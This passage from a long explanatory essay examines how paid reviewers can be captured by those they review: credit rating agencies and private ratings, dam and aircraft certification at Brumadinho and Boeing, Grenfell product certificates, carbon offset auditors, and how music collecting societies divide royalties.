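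The pattern of downgrades supports this explanation. The subcommittee's figures show how many AAA mortgage securities the agencies had cut to junk by February 2010:

| Year of issue | Backed by fixed-rate loans to good borrowers | Backed by subprime loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3% | 11% |
| 2005 | 39% | 53% |
| 2006 | 81% | 93% |
| 2007 | 92% | 91% |

By 2007 the agencies were as wrong about loans to good borrowers as about subprime loans. These figures count downgrades, though, and a security downgraded to junk can still repay most of what it owes.

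The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends charging issuers for ratings and points out that even in the crisis, mortgage securities and CDOs with higher ratings defaulted less often than those with lower ones. That ranking is useful, but investors and regulators also rely on the level of risk that a rating implies. If a tenth of AAA securities defaulted and half of BBB ones did, the ratings would rank them correctly, but a pension fund that bought only AAA would still be in trouble.

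Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers inflated ratings by shopping among agencies, but argues that the agencies also lacked skill. S&P's ratings stayed wrong between 2007 and 2009, when it could no longer win fees by inflating them. This is a good reason to doubt that a new payment system would fix everything, but an agency can also have reasons to avoid a downgrade long after it has collected the fee. In July 2006, S&P adopted a stricter mortgage model that required 40 percent more protection for BBB subprime securities, then chose not to retest the securities it had already rated. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, said that retesting would probably have led to downgrades, angry issuers and even angrier investors.

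The effects of poor models and of payment by issuers are also hard to separate. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006, while its revenue from rating mortgage deals soared. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, said that management would not pay for a better model because S&P already rated about 92 percent of the market and a better model would not bring in more revenue. A reviewer whose clients do not reward accuracy will probably spend too little on it, even if all its analysts are honest.

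Charging investors instead creates a different conflict of interest. Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that agencies paid by investors tended to favour the positions their clients already held. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably better at noticing it.

### Private credit and Egan-Jones

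An investor may even want an inflated rating before buying anything. This has become a concern in private credit, where investment funds and insurers lend directly to companies. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, estimated the market at $1.5 to $2 trillion at the end of 2024.

American insurers can hold less capital against loans with good ratings, so a generous rating lets an insurer write more business with the same money. Many of these ratings are "private letter ratings", which only the issuer and selected investors can see. American insurers held 2,850 privately rated securities in 2019 and 8,152 in 2023. Smaller agencies, including Egan-Jones and the Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), issued most of these ratings. These figures come from press articles that Scope Ratings, a European rival, submitted to the EU's financial markets regulator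 (*ESMA Call for Evidence*, 2026).

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which American state insurance regulators work together, compared private ratings with its own office's assessments. The private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB+. The gap was 3 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. Of the 109 securities that moved from the NAIC's assessment to a private rating in 2023, 80 percent received a higher rating and 4 percent a lower one.

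The second comparison exaggerates the agencies' leniency. An insurer will pay for a new rating mainly when it thinks the official one is too low, so most changes would be upward even if every agency were honest. KBRA called the study "statistically unsound", and the NAIC took it off its website in May 2025 for "further editorial work". Still, insurers have an obvious incentive to shop for higher ratings, and a wrong rating is harder to spot when most people cannot see it. The Bank for International Settlements, which advises central banks, warned in October 2025 that smaller agencies may face commercial pressure to inflate private ratings.

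Egan-Jones has drawn the most criticism. It had about 20 analysts and issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024, or roughly 180 per analyst. The firm replied that its analysts have more than 13 days on average for a new deal, and that many of its other ratings need less work. It also said that defaults on the private debt it rates are far below what its ratings predict, and that its public ratings were within 0.19 notches of another large agency's. The comparison of public ratings is weak evidence about private ratings, which other agencies' analysts may never see.

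In March 2026 the SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones could "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity" in response to the firm's application to rate asset-backed and government debt. This did not affect the firm's existing licences. Bermuda, where many insurers keep their reserves, had already removed Egan-Jones from its list of recognised agencies. Egan-Jones argues that it is independent because investors pay for most of its ratings, but a conflict of interest remains when those investors are insurers that need high ratings to reduce the capital they must hold.

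The collapse of Tricolor, an American company that sold cars and lent to buyers with weak credit, often comes up in the same arguments. KBRA rated the top tranche of Tricolor's securities AAA months before the company went bankrupt in 2025. Alternative Credit Investor's *Egan-Jones addresses Tricolor collapse as it defends ratings record* reports that Egan-Jones had not rated Tricolor. After the bankruptcy, Egan-Jones listed six warning signs, including collateral that Tricolor had pledged to more than one lender. American prosecutors have charged senior Tricolor executives with fraud. The case is therefore better evidence about how far any agency can trust a borrower's data than about private letter ratings or shopping.

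Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) observed rating committees for its *Credit Rating Agencies multi-firm review* (2025). It found much to approve of, including committees in which junior members voted first so that senior ones would not sway them. But it also found ineligible staff taking part in committees, delays in spotting errors, and chairs who had discussed a rating with the issuer before the meeting. In a second review, *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026), the FCA called for a clear separation between the staff who sell ratings and those who write the methods. Neither review measured whether the ratings were accurate.

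EU law on rating agencies does not cover private ratings, and in spring 2026 the EU regulator asked for evidence on whether it should worry about them. In Britain, the Bank of England's head of insurance supervision said in April 2026 that insurers may not substitute private ratings for their own assessments. KBRA has said it would welcome full regulation of its private ratings, and several people at rating agencies told the Financial Times they would happily publish them. Some lenders are much less keen, and one British lender told the financial news service 9fin that it would want to avoid publication "at all costs", even if some of its loans had to go unrated.

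### Debt from the AI building boom

The agencies are now rating a new kind of borrower with little history. GlobalCapital reports that a deal backed by a single redeveloped data centre in Illinois was getting AAA ratings in 2026. SpaceX, which has an AI business as well as satellites, sold $20 billion of bonds that summer. All three big agencies rated it investment grade although it was losing money. They had good reason in this case, since it held $94 billion in cash against $66 billion in liabilities.

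Anthropic and OpenAI will be harder to judge because they depend much more heavily on AI, and their computing costs have been rising about as fast as their revenue. The Financial Times has reported that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, which are advising on the two companies' stock market listings, were lobbying the rating agencies to rate both as investment grade once they list. GlobalCapital expects the agencies to come under pressure to drop ordinary measures such as free cash flow in favour of ones that make the new companies look stronger.

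The data centre deals resemble the mortgage securities of 2006 more closely than the corporate bonds do. A bank can adjust a deal's structure until the deal earns the rating the bank wants, and no agency has seen how data centres built for AI hold their value in a slump. But thousands of commentators have already pointed out the risks of AI debt, so a buyer who doubts a rating can compare it with plenty of criticism. Buyers of Vertical could not read the emails in which S&P's own staff expected it to fail.

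## Choosing, limiting and replacing the reviewer: certification bodies

A bad certificate can go unnoticed for much longer than a bad credit rating, which usually comes to light when the borrower defaults. A weak dam may stand for years, and flammable cladding looks harmless until there is a fire. Most certificates also show only that a product passed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it passed easily or barely.

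The firm under review can influence who reviews it, what the reviewer examines, how the reviewer words the findings, and whether the reviewer gets the next job. A firm that controls even one of these can often get the certificate it wants without asking anyone to lie.

### The engineers who refused and the engineers who signed

At 12:28 on 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho, in southeastern Brazil. The mine's owner, Vale, had offices and a canteen about a kilometre downstream, and the mud travelled at roughly 80 kilometres an hour. The collapse killed 270 people, 258 of them workers, according to the Brazilian labour inspectors' report, *Relatório de Análise de Acidente de Trabalho* (Ministério da Economia, 2019). Victims' families usually count 272, because two of the women who died were pregnant.

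Brazilian mining rules required regular declarations that Vale's dam was stable. Prosecutors say that the inspection firm Tractebel, part of the French group Engie, declined to certify it. Vale then told Tractebel it would no longer use the firm for the dam's regular inspections, citing differences over the criteria for judging safety. In September 2018 the German inspection company TÜV SÜD signed the declaration instead. Insurance Journal's *Brazil Miner Vale Fired Inspection Firm for Refusing to Certify Dam's Safety* (2019) reports that the prosecutors based this account on unnamed witnesses and that neither Vale nor Tractebel had yet commented.

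ECCHR's *Dammbruch von Brumadinho* (2026) reports that several firms had refused to sign before TÜV SÜD did. ECCHR is a human rights organisation that filed a criminal complaint in the case, so it is not a neutral source.

TÜV SÜD already knew the dam well, having written a longer review of it whose fourth revision is dated 24 August 2018. According to the labour inspectors, one of Vale's managers shared technical responsibility for the September declaration with a TÜV SÜD engineer.

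A dam's factor of safety is its strength divided by the load on it, and at 1.0 the dam is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for the case in which wet mining waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid, according to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019). The dam passed because TÜV SÜD used a threshold of 1.05, but many engineers want at least 1.3 in such a case.

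According to ECCHR, Brazilian investigators concluded that TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary lowered its standards to pass the dam. Internal emails suggest that its employees feared Vale would end their existing contracts if they refused. This is another case of a dominant client, and Vale could point to a firm that had just lost the work.

In the theory of shopping, a seller can gain even when reviewers are honest, because they make different mistakes. At Brumadinho, the reviewers seem to have disagreed less about the dam's condition than about how much risk they would sign for. If nine in ten engineering firms would refuse to certify a dam, the owner only has to find the tenth. High standards across most of a profession give little protection if the owner can keep asking and nobody has to report a refusal.

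TÜV SÜD has said its declaration described the dam's condition at the time the declaration was sent to Vale. Its chief executive, Axel Stepken, told Reuters that the operator was responsible for safety and that nobody knew what had happened on the site in the following four months, as Insurance Journal's *German Firm Quits Safety Inspection Business Following Brazilian Dam Collapse* (2019) reported. TÜV SÜD's report had warned Vale against using heavy equipment on the dam and recommended repairs, better data collection and instruments to detect small tremors.

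These warnings count in TÜV SÜD's favour, but it gave them to Vale in a long technical report, while the declaration itself was a pass. People suing TÜV SÜD argue that refusing the declaration would have led to evacuations, limits on the mine's operations and public warnings.

Vale may also have misled its reviewers. In the United States, the SEC (2022) charged it with manipulating safety audits from 2016 onwards, alleging that Vale knowingly used unreliable laboratory data, hid information from its auditors and removed auditors who threatened its stability declarations. Vale agreed in 2023 to pay $55.9 million without admitting or denying the allegations, according to NYU Law's *SEC v. Vale S.A*. If the allegations are true, TÜV SÜD was under pressure from its client and may also have had poor information.

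The courts have still not settled who was responsible. Brazilian prosecutors brought charges in February 2020, but arguments over which court should hear the case lasted until December 2022. Hearings against Vale, TÜV SÜD and people who had worked for them, on charges that include homicide, began on 23 February 2026, according to the regional federal court (TRF6, 2026). They are due to run until May 2027. In April 2026 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice reopened the case against Vale's former president, according to the federal prosecutors' *Informativo Nucrim* (MPF, 2026). In June it refused to end the prosecution of engineers from both companies (Correio da Manhã, 2026).

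More than 1,500 claimants are seeking about €600 million from TÜV SÜD in Munich, according to their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead, in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026). The engineers who certified the Brumadinho dam are due to give evidence there, according to Nascimento's *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (1 December 2026). Munich's public prosecutors are also investigating and expect to finish by early 2027.

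TÜV SÜD left the dam inspection business after the collapse, so it did lose business. But an engineer whose client wants a signature this month will worry little about legal liability that takes eight years or more to establish.

### Reviewers on the firm's own payroll

A manufacturer doesn't need to find a willing outsider if the law lets its own employees do the reviewing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, has delegated some of its checks to manufacturers' employees for decades. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers and dealt with them directly. Since 2009 Boeing has run its own unit of "authorised representatives". Boeing chose, paid and managed them, but they were supposed to act for the FAA when they checked a design.

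Boeing 737 MAX crashes off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated how the plane was approved and published its findings as *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

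The committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator test. The pilot judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing kept assuming, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the slow response, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.

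Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots who already flew older 737s needed simulator training for the MAX.

The committee also obtained a survey that Boeing ran among its authorised representatives in November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the MAX. Of those who replied, 39 percent perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

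These figures are high for people whose job was to check the company on the FAA's behalf. However, 61 percent of representatives perceived no pressure, and the figures do not measure how many gave in to it. Representatives who know that the company decides their pay and promotion can feel pressure even if no manager threatens to dismiss them.

Adding more reviewers from the same company may not help much. They share a manager and a deadline, so they may all stay quiet, much as mortgage securities defaulted together.

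There were also good arguments for delegation. Boeing's engineers often know more about a new system than the FAA's do. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. No passenger died in an accident on an American airline between February 2009 and April 2018, a period when the FAA delegated heavily. In January 2020, a special committee that the Transportation Department had appointed after the crashes concluded that delegation was sound.

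Deceit was also part of the problem. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the one who stood trial. Even a regulator that does every check itself can miss something the manufacturer hides.

Congress changed the arrangement in late 2020 without abolishing it. The FAA must now approve the individual representatives, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can face penalties. Boeing also reorganised the unit. In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress requested found that the new structure was better, but that Boeing could still retaliate against representatives, particularly through their salaries and their ranking for layoffs.

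The FAA had also taken back the final sign-off on each new MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it began sharing that job with Boeing again, in alternate weeks. The FAA can therefore compare its own inspections with Boeing's, which it could not do under full delegation.

### What the certifier examines and how it writes it up

An independent certifier can still give a misleading verdict if the manufacturer decides what it sees. The fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people in June 2017, exposed several ways manufacturers can do this. During an earlier refurbishment, builders covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, and put combustible foam insulation behind them. The official inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) examined how these products came to look acceptable for a tall building.

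The American-owned company Arconic made the panels, called Reynobond 55 PE. Builders could rivet them flat to a frame or fold them into boxes called cassettes, the form used at Grenfell. In fire tests in 2004 the cassettes performed far worse than the riveted panels. Arconic did not give the cassette result to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which manufacturers paid to assess building products. In 2008 the BBA issued one certificate that covered both versions and gave them the same fire rating.

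Celotex, which made most of the insulation, influenced the test itself. A wall containing its foam failed a large fire test at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that had become a private company. A second wall passed in May 2014, with fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards added in critical positions. The BRE's report did not mention the boards. The inquiry concluded that the BRE was complicit. Celotex then sold the insulation as suitable for buildings over 18 metres tall.

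That report disclosed that a wall containing Celotex's foam had passed, but not that the foam had needed extra protection to pass. A test of one complete wall is also weak evidence about a different wall, yet builders and their advisers often treated such a pass as approval of the insulation itself.

Certifiers' wording went wrong in a simpler way with a foam made by another company, Kingspan. In 2009 Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building inspectors, issued a certificate that described the foam as "of limited combustibility", a technical category in British building rules that the foam did not belong in. A busy inspector who saw the phrase had no reason to ask for the test results. The wording of a certificate can help a manufacturer more than a test report does, because far more people read it.

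The inquiry blamed the manufacturers for dishonesty, but found that their strategies had worked largely because of the certifiers. It described the BBA as incompetent and too willing to accommodate its customers. The BBA had to attract and keep manufacturers as clients while being rigorous on behalf of builders and residents, who paid it nothing, and the inquiry concluded that it never managed this conflict properly. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which was supposed to check the certifiers, had not supervised them closely enough either.

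These findings fit Barnett's argument that an established certifier can cut corners for a long time before its users leave. As with the rating agencies, it is hard to tell capture from poor work, because a certifier who is badly trained or short of time also asks too few questions.

Arconic rejected the inquiry's account and denied selling an unsafe product or misleading any certification body. Kingspan emphasised the finding that the panels were the main reason the fire spread, and it had supplied only a small part of the insulation. Kingspan's point is relevant to who caused the deaths, but it does not make the 2009 certificate's wording more accurate.

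The inquiry recommended that a single construction regulator issue the certificates. Manufacturers would have to give it a product's full testing history, including failed tests, and each certificate would include the test results behind it. In its 2025 response, the British government agreed to create a single regulator but not to let it issue certificates. It argued that a regulator that certified products would have its own conflict of interest when it later policed them.

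This is a fair worry, since an official who approved a product may be slow to admit a mistake. But the requirement to disclose every test does not depend on who issues the certificate. It would have been the most useful reform in the Reynobond case, where the decisive test already existed. Disclosure rules work less well when a manufacturer disguises the product itself, as a French breast implant maker did with inspectors from TÜV Rheinland, a different company from TÜV SÜD.

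### Hoping to be hired again

Even a certifier that has all the relevant information may go easy on a client it hopes to keep. This problem is unusually strong in the market for carbon offsets. An offset project, such as one that protects a forest, earns a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it supposedly keeps out of the air. Companies buy the credits to count against their own emissions. The largest registry, Verra, issues credits only after an auditor has checked the project, and the project's developer chooses and pays that auditor.

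The auditor has to judge what would have happened without the project, which nobody can observe. Suppose a developer expects loggers to cut down 1,000 hectares of forest, and the project protects all 1,000. If the loggers would have cut down only 200, four-fifths of the credits are for preventing logging that would not have happened, even though every tree is still standing when the auditor visits.

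Cynthia Giles, a former official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told the environmental news site Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit. Small biases can add up quickly, even when no single estimate looks outrageous. If the number of credits is the product of ten estimates, and the auditor accepts a figure that is 5 percent too generous for each one, the total is 63 percent too high.

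Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, argue that auditing cannot guarantee that carbon credits are real. They point to auditors' financial interest in pleasing the client and to self-serving bias, the largely unconscious habit of reading uncertain evidence in one's own favor. An auditor who tells a developer that its project deserves half the credits it claimed may not be hired for the next audit.

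In the longer report behind their article, Giles and Coglianese looked at 95 Verra projects that earlier research had found to be significantly overstating their benefits. The projects protected forests, changed how farmers grew rice or distributed cleaner cookstoves. Auditors had checked them 305 times. Of the 33 Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024, 21 had worked on at least one of these audits. This is the 64 percent figure cited in Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) and in much other criticism of the market.

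Giles and Coglianese picked the 95 projects because they were flawed, so the 64 percent figure is not the share of projects that auditors get wrong. It also does not show that the typical auditor is careless. An auditor with a 1 percent chance of making a serious mistake in each audit has a 63 percent chance of making at least one in 100 audits. A large share of auditors would therefore have a bad project on their record even if most were good at the job.

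The researchers wanted to test whether a few bad auditors caused the trouble, and the figure is evidence against that. It cannot show that payment by developers was the cause. To show that, a study would have to compare these projects with similar ones whose auditors did not depend on the developer. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat made this kind of comparison.

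Verra replied that the study relied on research that did not identify auditing as the fundamental problem. It said it had already suspended four auditors over rice projects and, since 2024, had scored auditors on consistency, accuracy and adherence to its standards. It also said new methods for calculating credits would improve the credits' quality.

Giles and Coglianese answered in a statement that REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* reproduces. They wrote that Verra had not disputed their main point, the conflict of interest when developers select and pay their own auditors. Criminal behaviour or honest mistakes might explain why a particular project earned too many credits, they said, but auditors had still approved the projects. They added that Verra is in a poor position to demand tougher audits because its own fees depend on the number of credits that projects claim.

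The suspensions are evidence that Verra will act against auditors in some cases, but they came after the failures. A scorecard will have little effect if strict auditors score well but still don't get clients.

The auditors' trade association, the International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, instead argued that auditors check whether a project follows the registry's rules, and that the registry is responsible for issuing credits. It also accused Giles and Coglianese of selective sampling. They replied that they had stated plainly that the sample did not represent all projects, and had chosen it to see whether the failures involved a few auditors or many.

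The association is probably right about what auditors are hired to do. If the registry's formula exaggerates how many trees loggers would have cut down, an honest auditor can apply it correctly and still approve credits that represent no real reductions. Benedict Probst told Mongabay that fixing the audits would not fix the flawed methods. In a 2024 review of 2,346 projects, his team estimated that more than 84 percent of the credits did not reflect real reductions.

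However, offset sellers have called auditors the "backbone" of the system, so a buyer would not guess that auditors vouch only for compliance with a formula. TÜV SÜD's chief executive similarly limited the certifier's responsibility after the Brumadinho dam collapse, saying that safety was the operator's job. In both markets, certificates were valuable because outsiders took them to mean more than the certifiers were prepared to defend.

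Transparency International U.S. wants to stop developers from choosing their own auditors, for example by assigning auditors at random from a qualified pool. Verra has called random assignment "complicated" and said that sending an auditor from another region could double the cost of an audit. Transparency International U.S. also wants registries to publish failed audits and show how often the same auditor and client have worked together. Publication should cost much less than random assignment. If the prosecutors have the sequence right, a similar publication rule for Brazilian mines would have made Tractebel's refusal public before another firm could sign.

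## Control by the largest members: music collecting societies

A collecting society represents songwriters, so it has no firm under review to please. When it bargains with a radio station, the society and its songwriters both want the highest possible fee. The risk of capture comes afterwards, when the members divide the money among themselves.

### From a blanket licence to a royalty payment

Suppose 500 radio stations want to play songs by 10,000 writers. Separate deals would take five million contracts. Through a collecting society, each writer and each station signs one contract, or 10,500 in all. Each station buys a blanket licence to play anything in the society's catalogue for a single fee, often based on the station's revenue or audience. Agreements between national societies extend the catalogue to most of the world's published music.

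The fee goes into a pool. The society deducts its running costs, and many European societies also take about 10 percent for cultural purposes (Towse 2012, *Economics of Copyright Collecting Societies and Digital Rights*). The society then matches the songs that stations played with a database of titles and owners, and divides the rest of the pool accordingly. Societies often estimate plays from playlists and charts, because tracking every broadcast would cost more and leave less to share out.

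Some plays don't match any song in the database. A station may have misspelled a title, a writer may never have registered a song, or a dead writer's children may not know they own a song. The society has already collected money for these plays through its blanket fee, so somebody has to decide who gets it.

Members usually vote on such rules, and higher earners often have more say. At Germany's GEMA, only members whose royalties have passed a minimum over several years vote as full members, while the rest elect delegates. This is reasonable because someone who lives on royalties has more at stake than someone who registered one song 20 years ago. With equal votes, hobbyists could outvote the people whose songs bring in most of the money.

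### How small writers' money can reach a large publisher

Suppose a society collects €100,000 and spends €10,000 on running costs. Stations played songs 90,000 times, so each play should earn €1. One large publisher's songs got 60,000 plays, and songs by 300 small writers got the other 30,000, or 100 per writer. The publisher employs people to register every song correctly. The small writers do not, and the society cannot match 10,000 of their plays to a writer.

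The society splits the €10,000 according to each member's share of the royalties it could match. The publisher has 60,000 of the 80,000 matched plays, or 75 percent, so it receives €7,500 of the small writers' money. A member then proposes spending €3,000 to find the missing owners.

| | Earned by their plays | Paid without the search | Paid after a successful search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large publisher | €60,000 | €67,500 | €58,000 |
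| 300 small writers together | €30,000 | €22,500 | €29,000 |

The search would bring the small writers €6,500 and cost the publisher €9,500. If votes are proportional to royalties, the publisher has 75 percent of them and can reject the proposal, even if the society's rules require a two-thirds majority. Each small writer has lost only €25, which is hardly enough to justify travelling to the assembly.

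Splitting leftover money by market share is fair if the unmatched plays are a random sample of all plays. Each member then gets back roughly what they lost, and the society saves the cost of searching. But small writers' songs probably go unmatched more often, because they have no staff to check their registrations.

### Late-night television in Spain

A society's largest members are those who receive the most under its own payout formula, which may have little to do with whose music people listen to. In Spain, members competed to control that formula.

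Spanish television channels paid a flat fee to the main society, the Sociedad General de Autores y Editores (SGAE). SGAE divided the money by minutes broadcast, regardless of audience size, so a song at four in the morning could earn as much as one in the evening. Channels also owned music publishing companies, so they could fill the night with their own publishers' music and recover a good part of the fee, according to Al Navío. Suppose a channel pays €10 million, its night-time music earns €4 million, and its publishing company takes half of that. The channel recovers €2 million, mostly at the expense of writers whose songs played in the daytime.

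Spaniards called this practice "the wheel". Music broadcast at night drew about 1 percent of the audience but earned 70 percent of the royalties that SGAE collected for music on television, according to El Plural's *18 detenido en la 'Operación Rueda' contra la SGAE*. Antón Reixa, a former SGAE president who blamed the wheel for his removal in 2013, wrote to members that eleven authors might have collected more than €25 million in five years.

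A channel could do much of this without breaking the law. But prosecutors also suspected fraud, and in 2017 police searched SGAE's headquarters and arrested 18 people. According to *Spain: Court probes 14 TV channels on music royalty fraud* (Del Valle, 2020), writers allegedly made small changes to existing songs, registered them as new under their own or relatives' names, and bribed producers to play them at night. The court was investigating a possible €100 million in misattributed royalties between 2006 and 2011. SGAE said in 2017 that the investigation concerned some of its more than 120,000 members and one former employee, and that its board had been fighting the practice for years.

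The world's biggest music publishers were among those who lost out. Warner/Chappell's head in Spain said its songs received about 1 percent of collections and called this "a joke", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spanish collection society SGAE, plagued by corruption claims* (2019). The three largest publishers asked to withdraw their catalogues in 2018. SGAE also gave extra votes to members who earned more, so those who profited from the wheel gained influence over the formula that paid them.

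Reform took years. SGAE approved a change meant to end the wheel in February 2015. In April 2018 CISAC, the societies' international confederation, assessed SGAE and made 17 recommendations, but little followed. CISAC reported that 90 percent of its member societies voted in May 2019 to suspend SGAE for a year. A month later SGAE's own members voted on the reforms. According to Complete Music Update, only 1,356 of the 18,000 members with voting rights took part, and 62.78 percent of them were in favour. The reforms failed because SGAE's rules required a two-thirds majority.

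SGAE adopted new statutes in early 2020, after a change in Spanish law and continued pressure from CISAC, which readmitted it in 2021 (CISAC, 2021). By then SGAE had held new board elections, adopted a code on conflicts of interest and capped night-time music at 20 percent of royalties. In 2022 its members agreed to divide television royalties by audience, airtime and advertising. The vote was 11,326 to 5,642, or just over two-thirds in favor, excluding abstentions (Creative Industries News, *Spain's SGAE changes its model for the distribution of television royalties*, 2022).

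SGAE now looks much healthier. It paid €360 million to 97,415 members in 2025, according to CISAC's *SGAE distributed 360 million euros among over 97,000 members in 2025*. Its fees fell to 16.57 percent, still well above what France's SACEM charges.

Several things changed at once in Spain, so it is hard to say what CISAC's suspension of SGAE achieved by itself. It did threaten members' royalties from abroad, which SGAE relies on foreign societies to collect and which honest and dishonest members both cared about. CISAC also suspended the Indian society IPRS in 2016 and readmitted it after a two-year reform programme. Other societies have good reason to act as a check, because a dishonest partner costs their own members money.

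### Leftover streaming money in the United States

Until 2021, American streaming services had to find the owners of many of the songs they played, and they often failed. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 introduced a blanket licence for copying songs in order to stream them, and provided for a single non-profit body, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), to collect the royalties. Streaming services pay the MLC's running costs separately, so these costs do not come out of songwriters' royalties.

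In 2021, 21 services handed The MLC royalties for 2007 to 2020 that they had been unable to match, about $397 million at the final rates. The MLC has since matched $317 million of this to songs and paid out $229 million. In February 2026 it was also holding $614.9 million in royalties from later streaming, according to its *2025 Annual Royalty Recap*. It had not matched $328.2 million of that to any song. Another $260.5 million belonged to known songs whose owners had not claimed their full shares, and the rest was on hold because of disputes and similar problems.

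The law requires the collective to distribute leftover money by market share after holding it for at least three years. According to the MLC's *Market Share Distributions*, these payments will start in April 2027 with royalties from January 2021. Each song that earned money from a given service in a given month will receive a proportional share of that service's leftover money for the month, so most of it will go to the owners of the most-streamed songs.

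Those owners also have the most influence over the collective. By law, it needed the support of the copyright owners who earned the largest share of royalties (Federal Register). Publishers hold ten of the 14 voting seats on its board, and songwriters hold four. Songwriter groups complained that the Copyright Office had not addressed the resulting conflicts of interest, according to a Billboard article on the Office's advice to wait at least five years before distributing the older money.

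The incentives match those in the worked example, but the collective has done better than they would predict. It has matched nearly 92 percent of the royalties it has processed. It will have held the money from 2021 for about six years, twice the legal minimum, and members can search the unmatched recordings for their own songs. The law also requires publishers to pass on at least half of any leftover money to songwriters.

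The collective argues that further searching brings diminishing returns. More than 95 percent of the unmatched recordings have earned less than $1 each, and they average 5 to 6 cents. But at that average, it would take about six billion recordings, many times more than any streaming service offers, to make up the $328 million in unmatched money. Nearly all of it must therefore come from the fewer than 5 percent of recordings that earned more than $1, and some of those are surely worth trying to match.

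In June 2026 the Copyright Office kept the collective in place after its first periodic review, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation as the statutory Mechanical Licensing Collective* (2026). The Office recommended that the collective disclose more about its match rates and how it invests the money it holds. The next review should begin in 2029.

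### Publishers' shares in Germany

Members can also vote to share money that the law gives to only some of them. VG Wort, a German society for writers of text, collects fees for private copying, among other things. For decades it generally paid publishers a fixed half of its income. Martin Vogel, an academic author, sued, and in April 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against VG Wort, holding that a society must pay the people whose rights earned the money. The law gave the copying fees to authors, and most publishers had brought in no rights to those fees.

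That November, a Berlin appeal court applied similar reasoning to GEMA after two musicians sued. GEMA had been giving publishers a third of the royalties for public performances and 40 percent of those for recordings. The court held that GEMA could not reduce a writer's royalties in this way unless the writer had transferred the claims to the publisher or agreed to share them. GEMA then asked its writers to confirm that their publishers should have a share.

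Neither society had hidden the arrangement, and authors and publishers had both approved the rules in their assemblies. Many publishers do useful work for their share, such as paying advances, registering songs and finding people to use them. GEMA has composers, lyricists and publishers vote separately on changes to its distribution rules, so publishers cannot outvote the writers. But an individual author who disagreed with the split had no practical way to refuse it until the courts gave authors that choice.

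German publishers then turned to parliament. A law passed in December 2016 let authors agree to share the money, and another in 2021 gave publishers a legal claim to part of the copying fees again, but set the author's default share at no less than two-thirds. Authors whose publishers had been taking half therefore ended up with a larger share than before, though a smaller one than they had won in court.

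### BMI and the private equity firm

Songwriters do not always own the body that represents them. American broadcasters founded Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI) in 1939 as a rival to the older American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), and continued to own it. Songwriters signed up with BMI but held no shares. BMI long operated without making a profit, but announced in 2022 that it would start making one. In 2024 its shareholders sold it to New Mountain Capital, a private equity firm, and BMI said the sellers would set aside $100 million of the proceeds for its songwriters and publishers.

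BMI said it aimed to pay out 85 percent of its licensing income and keep 15 percent for costs and profit. Its defenders argue that outside money can pay for better technology and raise the total collected, which is possible. A society that cut its payout from 90 to 85 percent would need to collect only about 6 percent more to pay writers the same amount. But a profit-making owner gains from every dollar it doesn't pay out, so writers depend on being able to leave.

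American songwriters can choose ASCAP instead of BMI. Writers and publishers run ASCAP themselves, and it distributed $1.696 billion in 2024 (Copyright Alliance, 2025). If BMI kept too much, successful writers could move, but moving is harder to organise for someone who earns $50 a year and may not notice the difference. *Joint Copyrights Management by Collecting Societies and Online Platforms* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its formal model, replacing collectives run for rights holders with commercial intermediaries weakens the rights holders' position. The paper is mainly about online platforms, so it is indirect evidence about BMI.

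### The case for the societies

Economists have mostly defended collecting societies' monopolies. Towse, who surveyed the research with Christian Handke in 2007, reports that studies have repeatedly found that a single society can usually do the job more cheaply than several, and that blanket licences are generally efficient. Building the databases and setting up the licences is expensive, but adding another song then costs very little. Nancy Gallini reached a similar view in 2011 by comparing collecting societies with patent pools, in which companies license their patents together, but she thought cheaper digital licensing might eventually favour more decentralised arrangements.

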